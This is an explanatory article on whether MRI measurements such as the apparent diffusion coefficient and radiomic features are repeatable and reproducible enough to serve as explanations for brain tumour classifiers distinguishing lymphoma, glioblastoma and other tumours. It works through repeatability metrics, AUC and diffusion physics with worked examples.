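# Whether MRI and radiomic features are stable enough to explain a brain tumour classifier

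## Tumour types, MRI measurements and what counts as an explanation

A brain tumour classifier is a computer program that identifies the type of tumour, such as glioblastoma or lymphoma, from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of a patient's head. Many of these programs also give measurements to justify the answer, such as how strongly the tumour took up a contrast agent, how freely water moves inside it, and how bright it looks beside normal brain. Radiomics is the wider practice of using fixed formulas to compute such numbers, often hundreds per scan, from an outlined part of an image. A measurement is a good reason for the program's answer only if another scan would give roughly the same value, if it also distinguishes tumour types in other hospitals, and if the program used it to reach that answer.

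Suppose a patient has a single mass deep in the brain that brightens after an injection of contrast agent, and a classifier labels it "lymphoma". The explanation provided with the label is a low apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) of 0.80 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. ADC measures how freely water moves in tissue. Most radiologists would accept this explanation, because lymphoma cells pack tightly and leave water little room to move.

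Published ADC values for lymphoma and high-grade glioma overlap, and typical averages differ between papers. *Tumor apparent diffusion coefficient combined with the lipid-to-creatine ratio for preoperative differentiation* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ADC in 38 patients with lymphoma and 45 with high-grade glioma, which includes glioblastoma. The average was 0.76 (standard deviation 0.13) for lymphoma and 1.00 (standard deviation 0.19) for glioma, in units of 10⁻³ mm²/s. A reading of 0.80 is close to the lymphoma average, but if the values follow a bell curve, about one glioma in seven would read as low or lower. *Spectrum of Neuroimaging Findings in CNS Lymphoproliferative Disorders* (Taborda, Kleinubing and colleagues, 2026) gives typical averages of 0.54 to 0.71 for lymphoma and 0.78 to 1.4 for glioblastoma, so the same reading of 0.80 would suggest glioblastoma.

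### What the label decides

Treatment for the two tumours differs from an early stage. For an operable glioblastoma, the *Canadian Expert Consensus Recommendations for the Diagnosis and Management of Glioblastoma* advise maximal safe resection, in which the surgeon removes as much tumour as possible without causing new disability. Radiotherapy and the drug temozolomide follow, a standard that *Extent of resection and its association with overall survival* dates to 2005.

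For suspected lymphoma, the European guideline *Primary central nervous system lymphomas* (Ferreri, Illerhaus and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with a stereotactic biopsy, in which a surgeon uses scan coordinates to guide a needle to the lesion. It advises against resection except in selected patients with rapidly rising pressure in the skull. The main first-line drug is high-dose methotrexate. The guideline also advises avoiding corticosteroids before the biopsy where possible, because they kill lymphoma cells as well as relieving swelling, and can leave the pathologist with nothing to find. *Corticosteroid response and biopsy decisions in tumefactive demyelination* (Wang and Guo, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which earlier steroid treatment roughly doubled the risk of a biopsy that gave no diagnosis.

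Mistaking a lymphoma for a glioma may therefore lead to an unnecessary major operation, and mistaking a glioblastoma for a lymphoma may delay necessary surgery. The guideline requires a pathologist to confirm lymphoma in tissue, so the scan alone does not determine treatment, but it does affect what happens before the pathology result arrives.

### What the images measure

An MRI scanner applies a strong magnetic field to the head, sends in pulses of radio waves and records the faint signal that hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, emit as they settle after each pulse. The nuclei settle at different speeds in different tissues. The operator can change the timing of the pulses to emphasise particular differences, and each setting produces its own kind of image, or sequence.

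A T1-weighted image shows anatomy, and fluid appears dark. Contrast-enhanced T1 is the same image taken after injecting a compound of the metal gadolinium. Healthy brain vessels hold the compound in, but it leaks out where a tumour has damaged the barrier between blood and brain, and the tissue there appears bright. Radiologists call this enhancement. A T2-weighted image shows watery tissue as bright, including the swelling (oedema) around a tumour, but the fluid in the brain's cavities is bright too. FLAIR is similar to T2 but suppresses the signal from that free fluid, so swelling beside a cavity stays visible. Clinical protocols usually combine these four types of image, according to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026).

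Diffusion-weighted imaging adds a pair of magnetic pulses that cancel out for water that has stayed in place and weaken the signal of water that has moved. The scanner records a signal S₀ without these pulses and a signal S_b with them, where b stands for their strength. The ADC follows from the two:

ADC = ln(S₀ / S_b) / b

Geng and colleagues used b = 1,000 s/mm², at which tissue with an ADC of 0.80 × 10⁻³ mm²/s keeps about 45% of its signal and tissue with an ADC of 1.00 × 10⁻³ mm²/s keeps about 37%.

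The division in that formula matters for explanations because it cancels any overall scaling of brightness by the scanner. If a scanner doubled every brightness value, S₀ and S_b would both double and the ADC would not change, which is why ADC has physical units. In a T1, T2 or FLAIR image, a brightness of 400 depends on the receiver settings, the coil and the manufacturer's software, so it can't be compared directly with the same value in another scan. Programs work around this by rescaling each image or by dividing the tumour's brightness by that of a reference, such as normal-looking tissue in the same image.

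A measurement in physical units can still depend on who takes it. The readers in Geng and colleagues' study placed their regions in the part of the enhancing tumour with the visibly lowest ADC, so an average over the whole tumour would generally have been higher. Even a distance lacks a usable unit when it is reported in pixels, because the number depends on image resolution. *XMorph* (2026) presents a classifier whose explanations include measurements such as the distance between tumour and skull. For one tumour that distance is 69.34 pixels, which would become nearly 139 at twice the resolution.

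### Five tumour types and their look-alikes

Glioblastoma, a fast-growing glioma without a mutation in the IDH genes, is the most common malignant tumour that starts in the brain. It typically shows a thick, irregular ring of enhancement around a dead (necrotic) centre, with swelling beyond the ring. Alam, Messer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnostic imaging and emerging image-guided neurointervention in brain tumors* that its solid parts often have low ADC.

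Primary CNS lymphoma is a cancer of white blood cells confined to the central nervous system. In its classification of blood cancers, the World Health Organization now prefers the name "primary CNS large B-cell lymphoma" for the main form, but most imaging papers keep the older name. The tumour tends to lie deep in the brain, beside the ventricles, to enhance evenly and to have a low ADC.

Brain metastases are tumours formed by cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body, most often the lung, breast, skin, kidney or gut. They usually appear as several sharply bounded, enhancing lumps near the border between grey and white matter.

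Meningioma, the most common non-malignant brain tumour, grows from the membranes around the brain. It normally enhances and presses on the brain from outside, although one meningioma in *XMorph* was deep in the brain, 69 pixels from the skull.

IDH-mutant gliomas carry a mutation that glioblastoma lacks, and they tend to occur in younger adults. The lower-grade ones are bright on T2 and FLAIR with little or no enhancement, though some are bright on T2 but comparatively dark on FLAIR. *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* (2025) calls this "T2–FLAIR mismatch" highly specific when present.

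Glioblastoma, lymphoma and metastasis cause most of the confusion, because all three enhance and can cause swelling. Metastases can be recognised by their number, but a solitary one may have the same ring, necrotic core and swelling as a glioblastoma. Both *Diagnostic, Therapeutic, and Prognostic Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and *Late enhancement and wash-out maps for differentiation of glioblastoma and metastases* stress this overlap.

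Lymphoma can also be confused with glioma, because some gliomas lack a dead centre and some lymphomas have one. *Histogram analysis based on DTI and NODDI for differentiating atypical high-grade glioma* cites figures of about 22% of high-grade gliomas without obvious necrosis and about 4% of lymphomas with ring enhancement. Taborda and colleagues cite a study of patients with healthy immune systems in which 9.8% of lymphomas had ring-like enhancement and another 24.8% enhanced unevenly. Among 58 lymphomas linked to the Epstein–Barr virus in *Radiological and FDG-PET imaging features*, 52 enhanced unevenly. So how far a doctor can trust even enhancement as a sign of lymphoma depends on which patients the hospital sees.

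Some mimics are not among the answers a classifier can give. Wang and Guo describe large patches of demyelination, an inflammatory loss of nerve insulation, that look like tumours and can restrict water movement at their edges. A program that can only choose among tumour types will label such a patch a tumour, perhaps with a low ADC as the explanation. Lymphoma can also arise in the membranes around the brain and look like a meningioma. *Dural Lymphomas Unmasked* recommends a biopsy first when lymphoma is a realistic possibility, rather than routinely starting with complete removal.

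### From scan to label

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of multiple machine learning algorithms*, built a classifier for almost exactly the opening case. It separates lymphoma from adult-type diffuse glioma, a family that takes in both glioblastoma and the IDH-mutant gliomas. They trained it on 115 patients from one hospital and tested it on 50 from another. Their steps are typical of the field:

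1. **Scan.** Each patient had contrast-enhanced T1, FLAIR and diffusion-weighted images and an ADC map.
2. **Preprocessing.** The team resampled every image to 1 mm cubes (voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels). They rescaled brightness by subtracting each image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and applied a statistical correction for differences between scanners, a step known as harmonisation.
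3. **Outlining.** Radiologists drew the region of interest slice by slice around the solid tumour, leaving out swelling and dead tissue.
4. **Feature extraction.** Software computed radiomic features from the region. Some summarise the spread of brightness values, and others, the texture features, describe how bright and dark voxels lie in relation to one another. Many studies add shape features such as volume.
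5. **Feature selection.** The team dropped features that changed too much when radiologists redrew the outlines of 20 patients, then removed near-duplicates. A regression method called LASSO, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero, thinned out the rest.
6. **Classifier.** Seven learning algorithms each learned a rule that turns the remaining features into a label.
7. **Attribution.** A method called SHAP assigned each feature a share of the model's output.

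Every step of the radiomics workflow involves choices that can alter the final numbers. Outlining, for example, is still mostly done by hand. In *MRI-Based Radiomics for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Biomarkers in Gliomas*, Agosti, Mapelli and colleagues (2026) found that 52 of 70 studies used manual outlines. Those studies predicted gene changes within gliomas rather than tumour type, but the workflow is the same. Only 7 of the 70 used diffusion-weighted images, so most of the models could not use ADC, the one common measurement with physical units.

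If researchers select features using data from all their patients and only afterwards set some patients aside for testing, the selection reflects the test patients and the score comes out too high. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, call this leakage and insist that researchers select features using only the training data. They add that the selected features often change when researchers resample the same patients.

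### How researchers score a classifier

Most classifiers output a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a tumour counts as lymphoma. Sensitivity is the share of lymphomas that the classifier labels correctly, and specificity is the share of other tumours that it correctly labels as not lymphoma. Geng and colleagues' main model combined ADC with a chemical measurement of fat in the tumour. At a cut-off of 0.30, it identified 36 of 38 lymphomas (sensitivity 0.95) and mislabelled 9 of 45 gliomas (specificity 0.80). At a cut-off of 0.70, it mislabelled only 4 gliomas but missed 10 lymphomas.

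The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up performance over all cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one type scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For a single measurement that follows a bell curve in both groups, it depends only on the means (m) and standard deviations (s):

AUC = Φ( (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

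Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With the ADC values from the opening case, the fraction is 0.24 / 0.23, or about 1.04, and the AUC is 0.85. Geng and colleagues obtained the same AUC directly from their patients. So ADC alone would rank a randomly chosen lymphoma and a randomly chosen glioma in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

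None of these scores is the probability that a "lymphoma" label is correct, which also depends on how common lymphoma is. In Geng and colleagues' sample, 46% of the patients had lymphoma, and 80% of the "lymphoma" labels were correct at the 0.30 cut-off. If lymphoma made up one in ten such masses, only about a third of those labels would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Lymphoma makes up 2% of all primary CNS tumours, according to Ferreri and colleagues, though its share of deep, enhancing masses is certainly higher.

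External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Liang and colleagues' best model using only image features had an AUC of 0.975 in the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.871 in a second hospital. Adding age, enhancement pattern and cystic change raised the AUC in the second hospital to 0.940. Performance can also stay high on external data. *Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model and biological correlates in brain glioblastoma-lymphoma differentiation*, with 1,109 patients from five centres, reached an external AUC of 0.98 using features that included the tumour's position in the brain. Only 18.8% of the 213 studies that Brak and colleagues reviewed included external validation, though the review covered outlining and other tasks as well as classification.

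### Three meanings of "because"

"Lymphoma, because the ADC is low" can be a claim about patients, the classifier or tissue. As a claim about patients, it means that lymphomas tend to have a lower ADC than the alternatives. As a claim about the classifier, it means that the output would change if the ADC value changed. As a claim about tissue, it means that the cells in this mass are packed so densely that water can hardly move. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

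Liang and colleagues' classifier shows how a statement can be true of patients without describing how the program classifies them. Their best combination of images was contrast-enhanced T1, diffusion-weighted and FLAIR, without the ADC map. The top-ranked feature in the SHAP analysis was a texture measure of how much patches of similar brightness vary in size in the contrast-enhanced image. If someone explained one of this model's lymphoma labels by saying "the ADC is low", that would fit lymphomas in general and might well fit the patient, but it would not describe the calculation. The model may have picked up water movement indirectly, since diffusion-weighted images carry some of the same information as the ADC map, but the explanation would not show whether it had.

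Conversely, an explanation can be faithful, meaning that it names what the model used, even when the tumours themselves don't differ in that feature. For example, the two tumour types could have the same ADC in a group of patients, but the lymphomas could have been scanned mostly on a machine that gives low readings. A model trained on these patients would learn to use ADC, and an explanation that named ADC would be faithful. But the difference in ADC would come from the scanner, and it would disappear in a hospital that scanned everyone on the same machine.

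Dense cells can cause a low ADC reading in masses other than lymphoma. The solid rim of a glioblastoma, for example, is also densely packed. If a model labelled a glioblastoma as lymphoma, a pathologist could confirm the dense cells under the microscope and the label would still be wrong, whether or not the model had used ADC.

Image data alone cannot close these gaps. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) points out that radiomics finds features associated with an outcome, and that an association is at best a starting point for testing cause. It also notes that models with nearly equal accuracy often rely on different features. Of the 23 models it cites, no two used exactly the same set. Those models predicted how radiation affects the brain, which is a different task from classifying tumours. Identifying the features one model used therefore does not explain how other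 models work, since an equally accurate model may have used different ones.

The features that an explanation ranks highly sometimes seem to match known radiological signs. In *T2-FLAIR digital subtraction radiomics versus neuroradiologist visual assessment for differentiating IDH-mutant astrocytomas*, the feature SHAP ranked first measures asymmetry in brightness in an image made by subtracting FLAIR from T2, which is roughly what the mismatch sign would produce. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't establish that the explanation is correct, because a familiar sign would sound just as convincing if the model had never used it.

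### Four conditions for a trustworthy reason

For "low ADC" to justify the label in the opening case, four things have to be true:

1. **The measurement is consistent.** The same patient should give nearly the same value on a second scan (repeatability), and also with another scanner, reader or software package (reproducibility). When Geng and colleagues had two readers measure the same images, the readings could differ by about 0.11 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. A second reader might thus have put the mass at 0.91, closer to the glioma average than to the lymphoma average.
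2. **The feature separates the tumour types elsewhere.** A gap between lymphoma and glioma in the training hospital has to reappear in hospitals with other scanners and other patients.
3. **The feature reflects the tumour.** Its link with the label must not come from a confounder, something other than tumour type that goes along with both. In Liang and colleagues' training group the lymphoma patients averaged 61 years of age and the glioma patients 48, so any feature that changes with age would appear to tell the two tumours apart.
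4. **The model used it.** The output has to depend on the ADC value, and a plausible sentence added after the label is no evidence that it does.

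## What it means for a feature to be stable

Researchers use "stable" in several senses when they describe an imaging feature. The feature's value may stay the same when someone repeats the measurement, or it may still separate two tumour types at a new hospital. A selection algorithm may keep choosing the feature when the patients change, or high values may keep favouring the same tumour type. A feature can be stable in any one of these senses but not the others, so a claim of stability is hard to interpret unless researchers say which one they tested.

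### Repeatability and reproducibility

*The emerging science of quantitative imaging biomarkers terminology and definitions* (Kessler, Barnhart and colleagues, 2014) formally defines repeatability and reproducibility for the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, which the Radiological Society of North America founded to make scan measurements comparable. Repeatability requires the same scanner, protocol, operator and place, and a short interval between measurements so that the patient has little time to change.

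Kessler and colleagues' definition of reproducibility allows only the place, operator and scanner to differ, while the procedure and settings stay fixed. Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, also allow the imaging method to change. This wider definition, which includes changes in protocol and software, suits tumour classifiers better because two hospitals rarely scan with identical settings. However, Schwier, van Griethuysen and colleagues (2019), in *Repeatability of Multiparametric Prostate MRI Radiomics Features*, note that other papers use "reproducibility" or "stability" for what Schwier's group calls repeatability.

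Ye and colleagues treat a reading as a sum:

reading = true value + scan noise + scanner shift + patient–scanner interaction

Scan noise differs with every scan, even under identical conditions. The scanner shift is the same for every patient on that machine. The interaction covers errors that, on a particular scanner, affect some patients more than others. Patients with tumours near the air-filled sinuses are an example, because diffusion images tend to distort there. A repeatability study estimates the variance of the scan noise alone, while a reproducibility study estimates the combined variance of all three errors. A scanner that always reads 0.15 too high can therefore have perfect repeatability. Kessler and colleagues call this constant error bias, and calculating it requires knowing the true value.

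### Error in the feature's own units

The within-subject standard deviation (wSD) is the typical spread of repeated readings around one patient's own average. If n patients each have two scans and d is the difference between a patient's two readings, then

wSD = √( Σd² / 2n )

The repeatability coefficient turns this into a limit for the difference between two readings:

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × wSD = 2.77 × wSD

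The √2 accounts for error in both readings, and the 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Two readings of an unchanged patient should differ by less than this amount 95% of the time. If the readings come from different scanners or readers, the same calculation gives the reproducibility coefficient.

*Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* reports a wSD for ADC of 0.06 × 10⁻³ mm²/s in soft-tissue sarcoma, which gives a repeatability coefficient of 0.17. If brain tumours had the same error, the mass that measured 0.80 in the opening case could, on the next scan, measure anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97, which is close to the average for high-grade glioma. Only seven patients had usable repeat scans, and the 95% confidence interval for the wSD ran from 0.03 to 0.09, so the true repeatability coefficient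 could be as low as 0.08 or as high as 0.25.

The within-subject coefficient of variation (wCV) is the wSD divided by the mean, usually given as a percentage. It was 5.8% for ADC in the sarcoma study. A percentage is the better summary when the error grows with the reading. The sarcoma researchers found this pattern in two other measurements but not in ADC, so they used percentage limits for those two and an absolute limit for ADC.

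The wCV has no units, so researchers can use it to compare different kinds of features, but it becomes unreliable when the mean is near zero. *Comparing repeatability metrics for quantitative susceptibility mapping in the head and neck* raises this problem for magnetic susceptibility, which can be positive or negative. MRI brightness has the same problem after some preprocessing. Liang and colleagues, for example, subtracted each image's mean, which leaves values on both sides of zero. A region that averages 0.01 on that scale would have a very large wCV even if its readings barely changed.

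The repeatability coefficient works near zero, but it keeps the feature's units. Schwier and colleagues note that it therefore can't be used to compare features on different scales, such as tumour volume and a texture measure. Neither figure includes the differences between patients, so neither is enough on its own to judge whether an error is large enough to matter.

### Intraclass and concordance correlation

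The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the measurement error with the spread among patients:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance within patients)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if repeated readings are identical, and it approaches 0 if nearly all the variation is error. Suppose repeated readings of one patient have a variance of 4, which is a within-subject standard deviation (wSD) of 2. In a cohort whose true values have a variance of 36, the ICC is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.90. In a cohort whose true values have a variance of only 4, it is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.50. The scanner, the protocol and the error are the same in both cohorts, and the repeatability coefficient is 5.5 in both. The ICC is lower in the second cohort only because its patients differ less from one another.

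The mix of tumour types has a similar effect. ADC varied less among the lymphomas in Geng and colleagues' study than among the gliomas. With the sarcoma study's error of 0.06, the ICC would therefore be 0.79 for the lymphomas alone and 0.90 for the gliomas alone. It would be 0.91 for all the patients together, because the difference in ADC between the two tumour types adds to the spread. This is why Ye and colleagues insist that the patients in a repeatability study should represent the population in which doctors will use the measurement.

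The ICC also has several versions. An *absolute-agreement* ICC counts a constant difference between two sets of readings as error, while a *consistency* ICC ignores it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias. The choice can decide the result of a scanner study. *Effects of alterations in positron emission tomography imaging parameters on radiomics features* reports a test of scanner settings that used the consistency version, so a setting that added the same amount to every reading would have scored a perfect 1.

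For two scanners, Ye and colleagues suggest the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). If the readings have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, then

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / ( s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)² )

Pearson correlation (r) measures only how closely paired readings follow a straight line. If scanner B reads exactly 0.15 higher than scanner A for every patient, r is 1 even though no pair of readings agrees. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) penalises this shift, but it also depends on which patients took part. For the same shift, the CCC would be 0.79 with the spread of values in Geng and colleagues' whole cohort, and 0.60 with the spread among their lymphomas alone. Because the CCC combines shift and scatter in one number, a low value could come from either, and only a known shift can be corrected by subtraction.

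### The usual cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.90

Many radiomics teams keep only the features whose ICC exceeds 0.75 or 0.90. At an ICC of 0.75, the standard deviation between patients is about 1.7 times the wSD, and at 0.90 it is 3 times the wSD. A team can therefore keep more features by recruiting more varied patients, even if its measurements are no more repeatable.

The labels for ICC values also differ. *Acquisition repeatability of MRI radiomics features in the head and neck* uses a common scale on which values from 0.75 to 0.90 are "good" and values above 0.90 are "excellent". *Reproducibility for Hepatocellular Carcinoma CT Radiomic Features* calls everything above 0.75 "excellent". On an older scale that Kessler and colleagues describe as subjective, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". An ICC of 0.78 could therefore be called "good", "excellent" or "substantial". *Impact of Different Energy Levels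 of Virtual Monoenergetic Reconstructions on Radiomic Features* notes that no universal standard exists and adopts 0.9 as a cautious threshold for concordance.

In the head and neck study, researchers labelled each feature by the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. This guards against lucky results in small samples, but not against a cohort with an unusually wide spread of values. Schwier and colleagues instead compared every feature with tumour volume in the same patients. They scanned 15 men with confirmed or suspected prostate cancer twice within two weeks. On the ADC images, volume had an ICC of 0.99 for the whole prostate but only 0.70 for the tumours, which were all smaller than 0.8 ml. A fixed cut-off of 0.75 would have discarded tumour volume, which doctors already consider useful.

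A classifier needs features whose measurement error is small compared with the difference between tumour types. The ICC doesn't measure this. Head size would have an excellent ICC, because it varies among adults and hardly changes between scans, but it wouldn't help tell lymphoma from glioma. Schwier and colleagues say that good repeatability is necessary for a feature to predict well, but not sufficient. For ADC, the difference between Geng and colleagues' two averages was 0.24, four times the sarcoma study's wSD. If the error is similar in the brain, that comparison is more relevant to diagnosis than the ICC.

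### Stable values and stable separation

The AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so a feature can keep the same AUC even if all its values change. Suppose hospital A has the ADC averages and spreads that Geng and colleagues reported, and hospital B has identical patients but a scanner that adds 0.15 to every reading. The AUC is 0.85 in both hospitals.

Suppose that hospital A's program labels a mass as lymphoma when its ADC is below 0.88, halfway between the two averages. If the readings follow bell curves, this rule correctly labels 82% of lymphomas and 74% of gliomas in hospital A. In hospital B, it correctly labels only 41% of lymphomas but 92% of gliomas. The mass from the opening case would read 0.95 there, so the program would label it a glioma. Raising the cut-off to 1.03 would restore the original performance, but only if someone in hospital B knew about the shift.

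Random error, unlike a constant shift, lowers the AUC. Ye and colleagues simulated 28 breast cancer patients in whom a contrast-based MRI measurement predicted the response to chemotherapy. The average AUC fell and its confidence interval widened as they added error. The AUC formula for normally distributed measurements, applied to their means and standard deviations, gives about 0.88 with no error and 0.80 when the error has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

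A difference between group averages may be too small to help with one patient. *Test-retest reliability of myelin imaging in the human spinal cord* reports statistically significant group differences that were similar in size to, or smaller than, the error between repeat scans. Averaging over many people cancels much of the random error, but an explanation for a single patient usually uses only one scan.

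Conversely, the values can agree perfectly while the separation nearly disappears. A hypothetical hospital C has a scanner that gives exactly the same ADC as hospital A's for any given patient. Most of its gliomas are solid and densely packed, with an average ADC of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.13, while its lymphomas still average 0.76. The AUC is now 0.59, barely better than guessing. Every reading is correct, but "low ADC" has become a poor reason for choosing lymphoma. Improving the scanner would not help, because the difference is in the patients.

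### Stable selection and stable direction

Even if every feature value were perfectly repeatable, the features selected could still depend on which patients were included. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* treats this as a statistical problem, separate from the reproducibility of the imaging, and warns that removing a few patients can be enough to change the selection.

To test this, researchers can draw many random subsets of the training patients, repeat the selection on each and compare the results. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two selected sets, A and B:

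Jaccard index = number of features in both sets / number of features in either set

Suppose one run selects mean ADC, enhancement ratio, volume and FLAIR ratio, and another selects mean ADC, enhancement ratio, sphericity and ADC variance. Together the runs select six different features and share two of them, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. The index ranges from 0 for sets with no features in common to 1 for identical sets.

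Whether 0.33 is good depends on the share of the available features that the algorithm selects. On average, two random choices of 4 features from 100 would score about 0.02, while two random choices of 50 from 100 would score about 0.33. The index also counts near-duplicates as mismatches, such as mean ADC in one run and median ADC in another, although the two features measure almost the same thing and a doctor would read them the same way.

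Another check is how often each feature is selected across the runs. Neha and Shukla take a low frequency as a sign that a feature is not robust and is unlikely to generalise. But near-duplicate features can each have a low frequency because different runs select different ones, even when the underlying property appears in every run. This instability comes from changing the patients, and is separate from the disagreement that can arise when different methods rank the features of one finished model.

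A feature can also appear in every run while its effect changes direction. Suppose one run produces a score of 3 × mean ADC − 2 × median ADC, and another produces −2 × mean ADC + 3 × median ADC. Both runs use the same two features, so the Jaccard index is 1. If the mean and median are nearly equal, both scores are close to the mean ADC and the two models give almost the same labels. But a higher mean ADC raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other, so explanations that list the features separately would contradict each other.

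The direction of a feature's effect can also reverse between hospitals. If a feature has an AUC of 0.65 in one hospital and 0.35 in another, with the same tumour type treated as positive, high values favour opposite tumour types in the two hospitals. Some software subtracts any AUC below 0.5 from 1, which would turn the second result into 0.65 and make the feature look consistent. Researchers therefore need to report both the sign and the size of the effect in each hospital or resample.

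### What common study designs test

Having two readers outline the same scan tests how much a feature depends on the outline. In Mitoi, Mititelu and colleagues (2026), *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma*, two physicians outlined the breast tumours of 42 patients on positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which map the uptake of a radioactive tracer. Of 107 features, 81 had an ICC of at least 0.90, but shape features that depended on the tumour's greatest extent scored only 0.10 to 0.25. Both physicians corrected an automatic outline by hand, which probably raised their agreement.

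All 42 patients were scanned on the same scanner, and both readers measured the same images. Any noise or shift the scanner introduced was therefore the same in both readings and cancelled out when the researchers compared them. The readers could have agreed just as well if the scanner had doubled every brightness value.

Scan noise can make agreement between readers look better. Suppose that outlining adds a variance of 1 in the cohort from the ICC example, where the patients' true values and the scan noise each have a variance of 4. Two readers of the same scan would have an ICC of 8/9, or 0.89, because the noise in each scan counts as a difference between patients. If each patient had two scans with a new outline on each, the ICC would be 4/9, or 0.44. Liang and colleagues removed features that changed after radiologists redrew 20 outlines, which tested stability to outlining but not to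 scan noise.

In same-day rescanning, the patient leaves the scanner, lies down again and has a second scan with the same protocol. This measures variation from scan noise and changes in position, and also from outlining if someone redraws each region. It doesn't measure differences between scanners, because both scans come from one machine. According to Ye and colleagues, most such studies scan each person only twice because of the cost and effort.

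Contrast agents make it harder to test stability with repeat scans, because the body needs time to clear the first dose. Ye and colleagues cite a usual gap of at least 24 hours between scans that track the agent over time. The tumour may change during a longer gap, particularly if it is a lymphoma and the patient starts corticosteroids. The difference between the scans would then include real change as well as measurement error.

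In a **travelling-volunteer study**, one person visits several scanners within a short time, so differences between the readings come from the scanners and ordinary scan noise. With several volunteers and repeat scans at each site, researchers can also estimate whether a scanner affects some people more than others. If each hospital scans different people, researchers can't estimate this, and a difference between hospitals could come from either the scanners or the patients. However, the volunteers are usually healthy. Their scans can reveal a shift in measurements of normal brain tissue, but they have no tumour whose enhancement, texture or outline could vary.

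A phantom is a manufactured object with known properties, which lets researchers measure bias as well as repeatability. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Whole Process of Standardization of Diffusion-Weighted Imaging*, scanned a diffusion phantom on four machines and found ADC readings 0.4% to 2.3% below the true values, with a wCV of at most 0.3%. In healthy brain tissue and fluid of 17 stroke patients, the wCV was about 2%. It may be higher partly because the patients' scans came from separate visits, but patients also move and have a pulse. A phantom result is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for tumours.

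An ICC from a phantom needs particular care because the spread between subjects doesn't come from patients. *Repeatability of 18F‐FDG PET radiomic features* counted each sphere or printed insert as a separate subject, so more varied inserts would have raised the ICC. The PET study of scanner settings more usefully compared each feature's variation across scanners with its variation among lung cancer patients, and checked whether the phantom's average was close to the patients' average. The same comparison for brain tumours would need the spread within each tumour type as well as the gap between types.

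## The apparent diffusion coefficient

Researchers have measured ADC repeatedly in the same people and have also compared it across tumour types, so its measurement error can be compared with the differences between tumour types. The error is usually a few per cent. Published cut-offs for lymphoma differ by much more, partly because teams measure different parts of the tumour. ADC values in this section are in units of 10⁻³ mm²/s unless another unit is given.

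### From signal loss to ADC

A diffusion scan loses signal where water moves between its two magnetic pulses, because the moving molecules fall out of step with their neighbours. If all the water in a voxel moves equally freely, each increase in the pulse strength b removes the same fraction of the remaining signal. The result is exponential decay:

S(b) = S(0) · exp(−b · ADC)

Dividing both sides by S(0), taking logarithms and dividing by −b gives the earlier formula for ADC:

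ADC = ln( S(0) / S(b) ) / b

Suppose a voxel has a signal of 1,000 without the pulses and 450 at b = 1,000 s/mm². The ratio is 2.22, its natural logarithm is 0.80, and dividing by 1,000 gives an ADC of 0.80 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. If the second signal were 430, the ADC would be 0.84 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. Each 1% error in the weakened signal shifts the ADC by about 0.01 × 10⁻³ mm²/s at this b-value and by about 0.02 × 10⁻³ mm²/s at b = 500 s/mm².

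When a scan includes more than two b-values, software plots the logarithm of the signal against b and fits a straight line, whose slope is −ADC. *Stability of ADC measurements in diffusion MRI* (2025), a multi-centre phantom study, found that this gave more consistent ADCs than using two points. The software repeats the calculation in every voxel to make an ADC map. A reader outlines a region on the map and usually takes the average ADC inside it.

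### Why dense tumours tend to have a low ADC

Tightly packed cells lower the ADC because their membranes obstruct the movement of water, so more of the signal remains. Lymphoma is the standard example. *Diagnostics and treatment delay in primary central nervous system lymphoma* reports restricted water movement in about 90% of patients and links it to cell density.

Besides cell density, Choi and colleagues list fluid viscosity, membrane permeability and blood flow as influences on the ADC. Nerve fibres and their fatty sheaths also hinder water in healthy white matter. Grech-Sollars, Hales and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-centre reproducibility of diffusion MRI parameters for clinical sequences in the brain*, measured an average ADC of 0.70 in the white matter of healthy volunteers. Neska-Matuszewska, Bladowska and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiation of glioblastoma multiforme, metastases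 and primary central nervous system lymphomas*, measured an average of 0.73 in lymphomas. A low ADC therefore shows that water is hindered but does not identify the cause.

Blood flow matters because it makes the result depend on the b-value. Blood in small vessels moves quickly and in many directions, so its signal disappears at low b-values, and the total signal no longer follows a single exponential. If blood supplies a fraction f of the signal, and the rest of the water has a diffusion coefficient D, a scan with b = 0 and one high b-value gives

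ADC = D − ln(1 − f) / b

Grech-Sollars and colleagues estimated f at about 0.10 and D at 0.75 in grey matter. With those values, the formula gives an ADC of 0.86 at b = 1,000 and 0.96 at b = 500 for the same tissue. They measured an average ADC of 0.83 with ordinary clinical settings.

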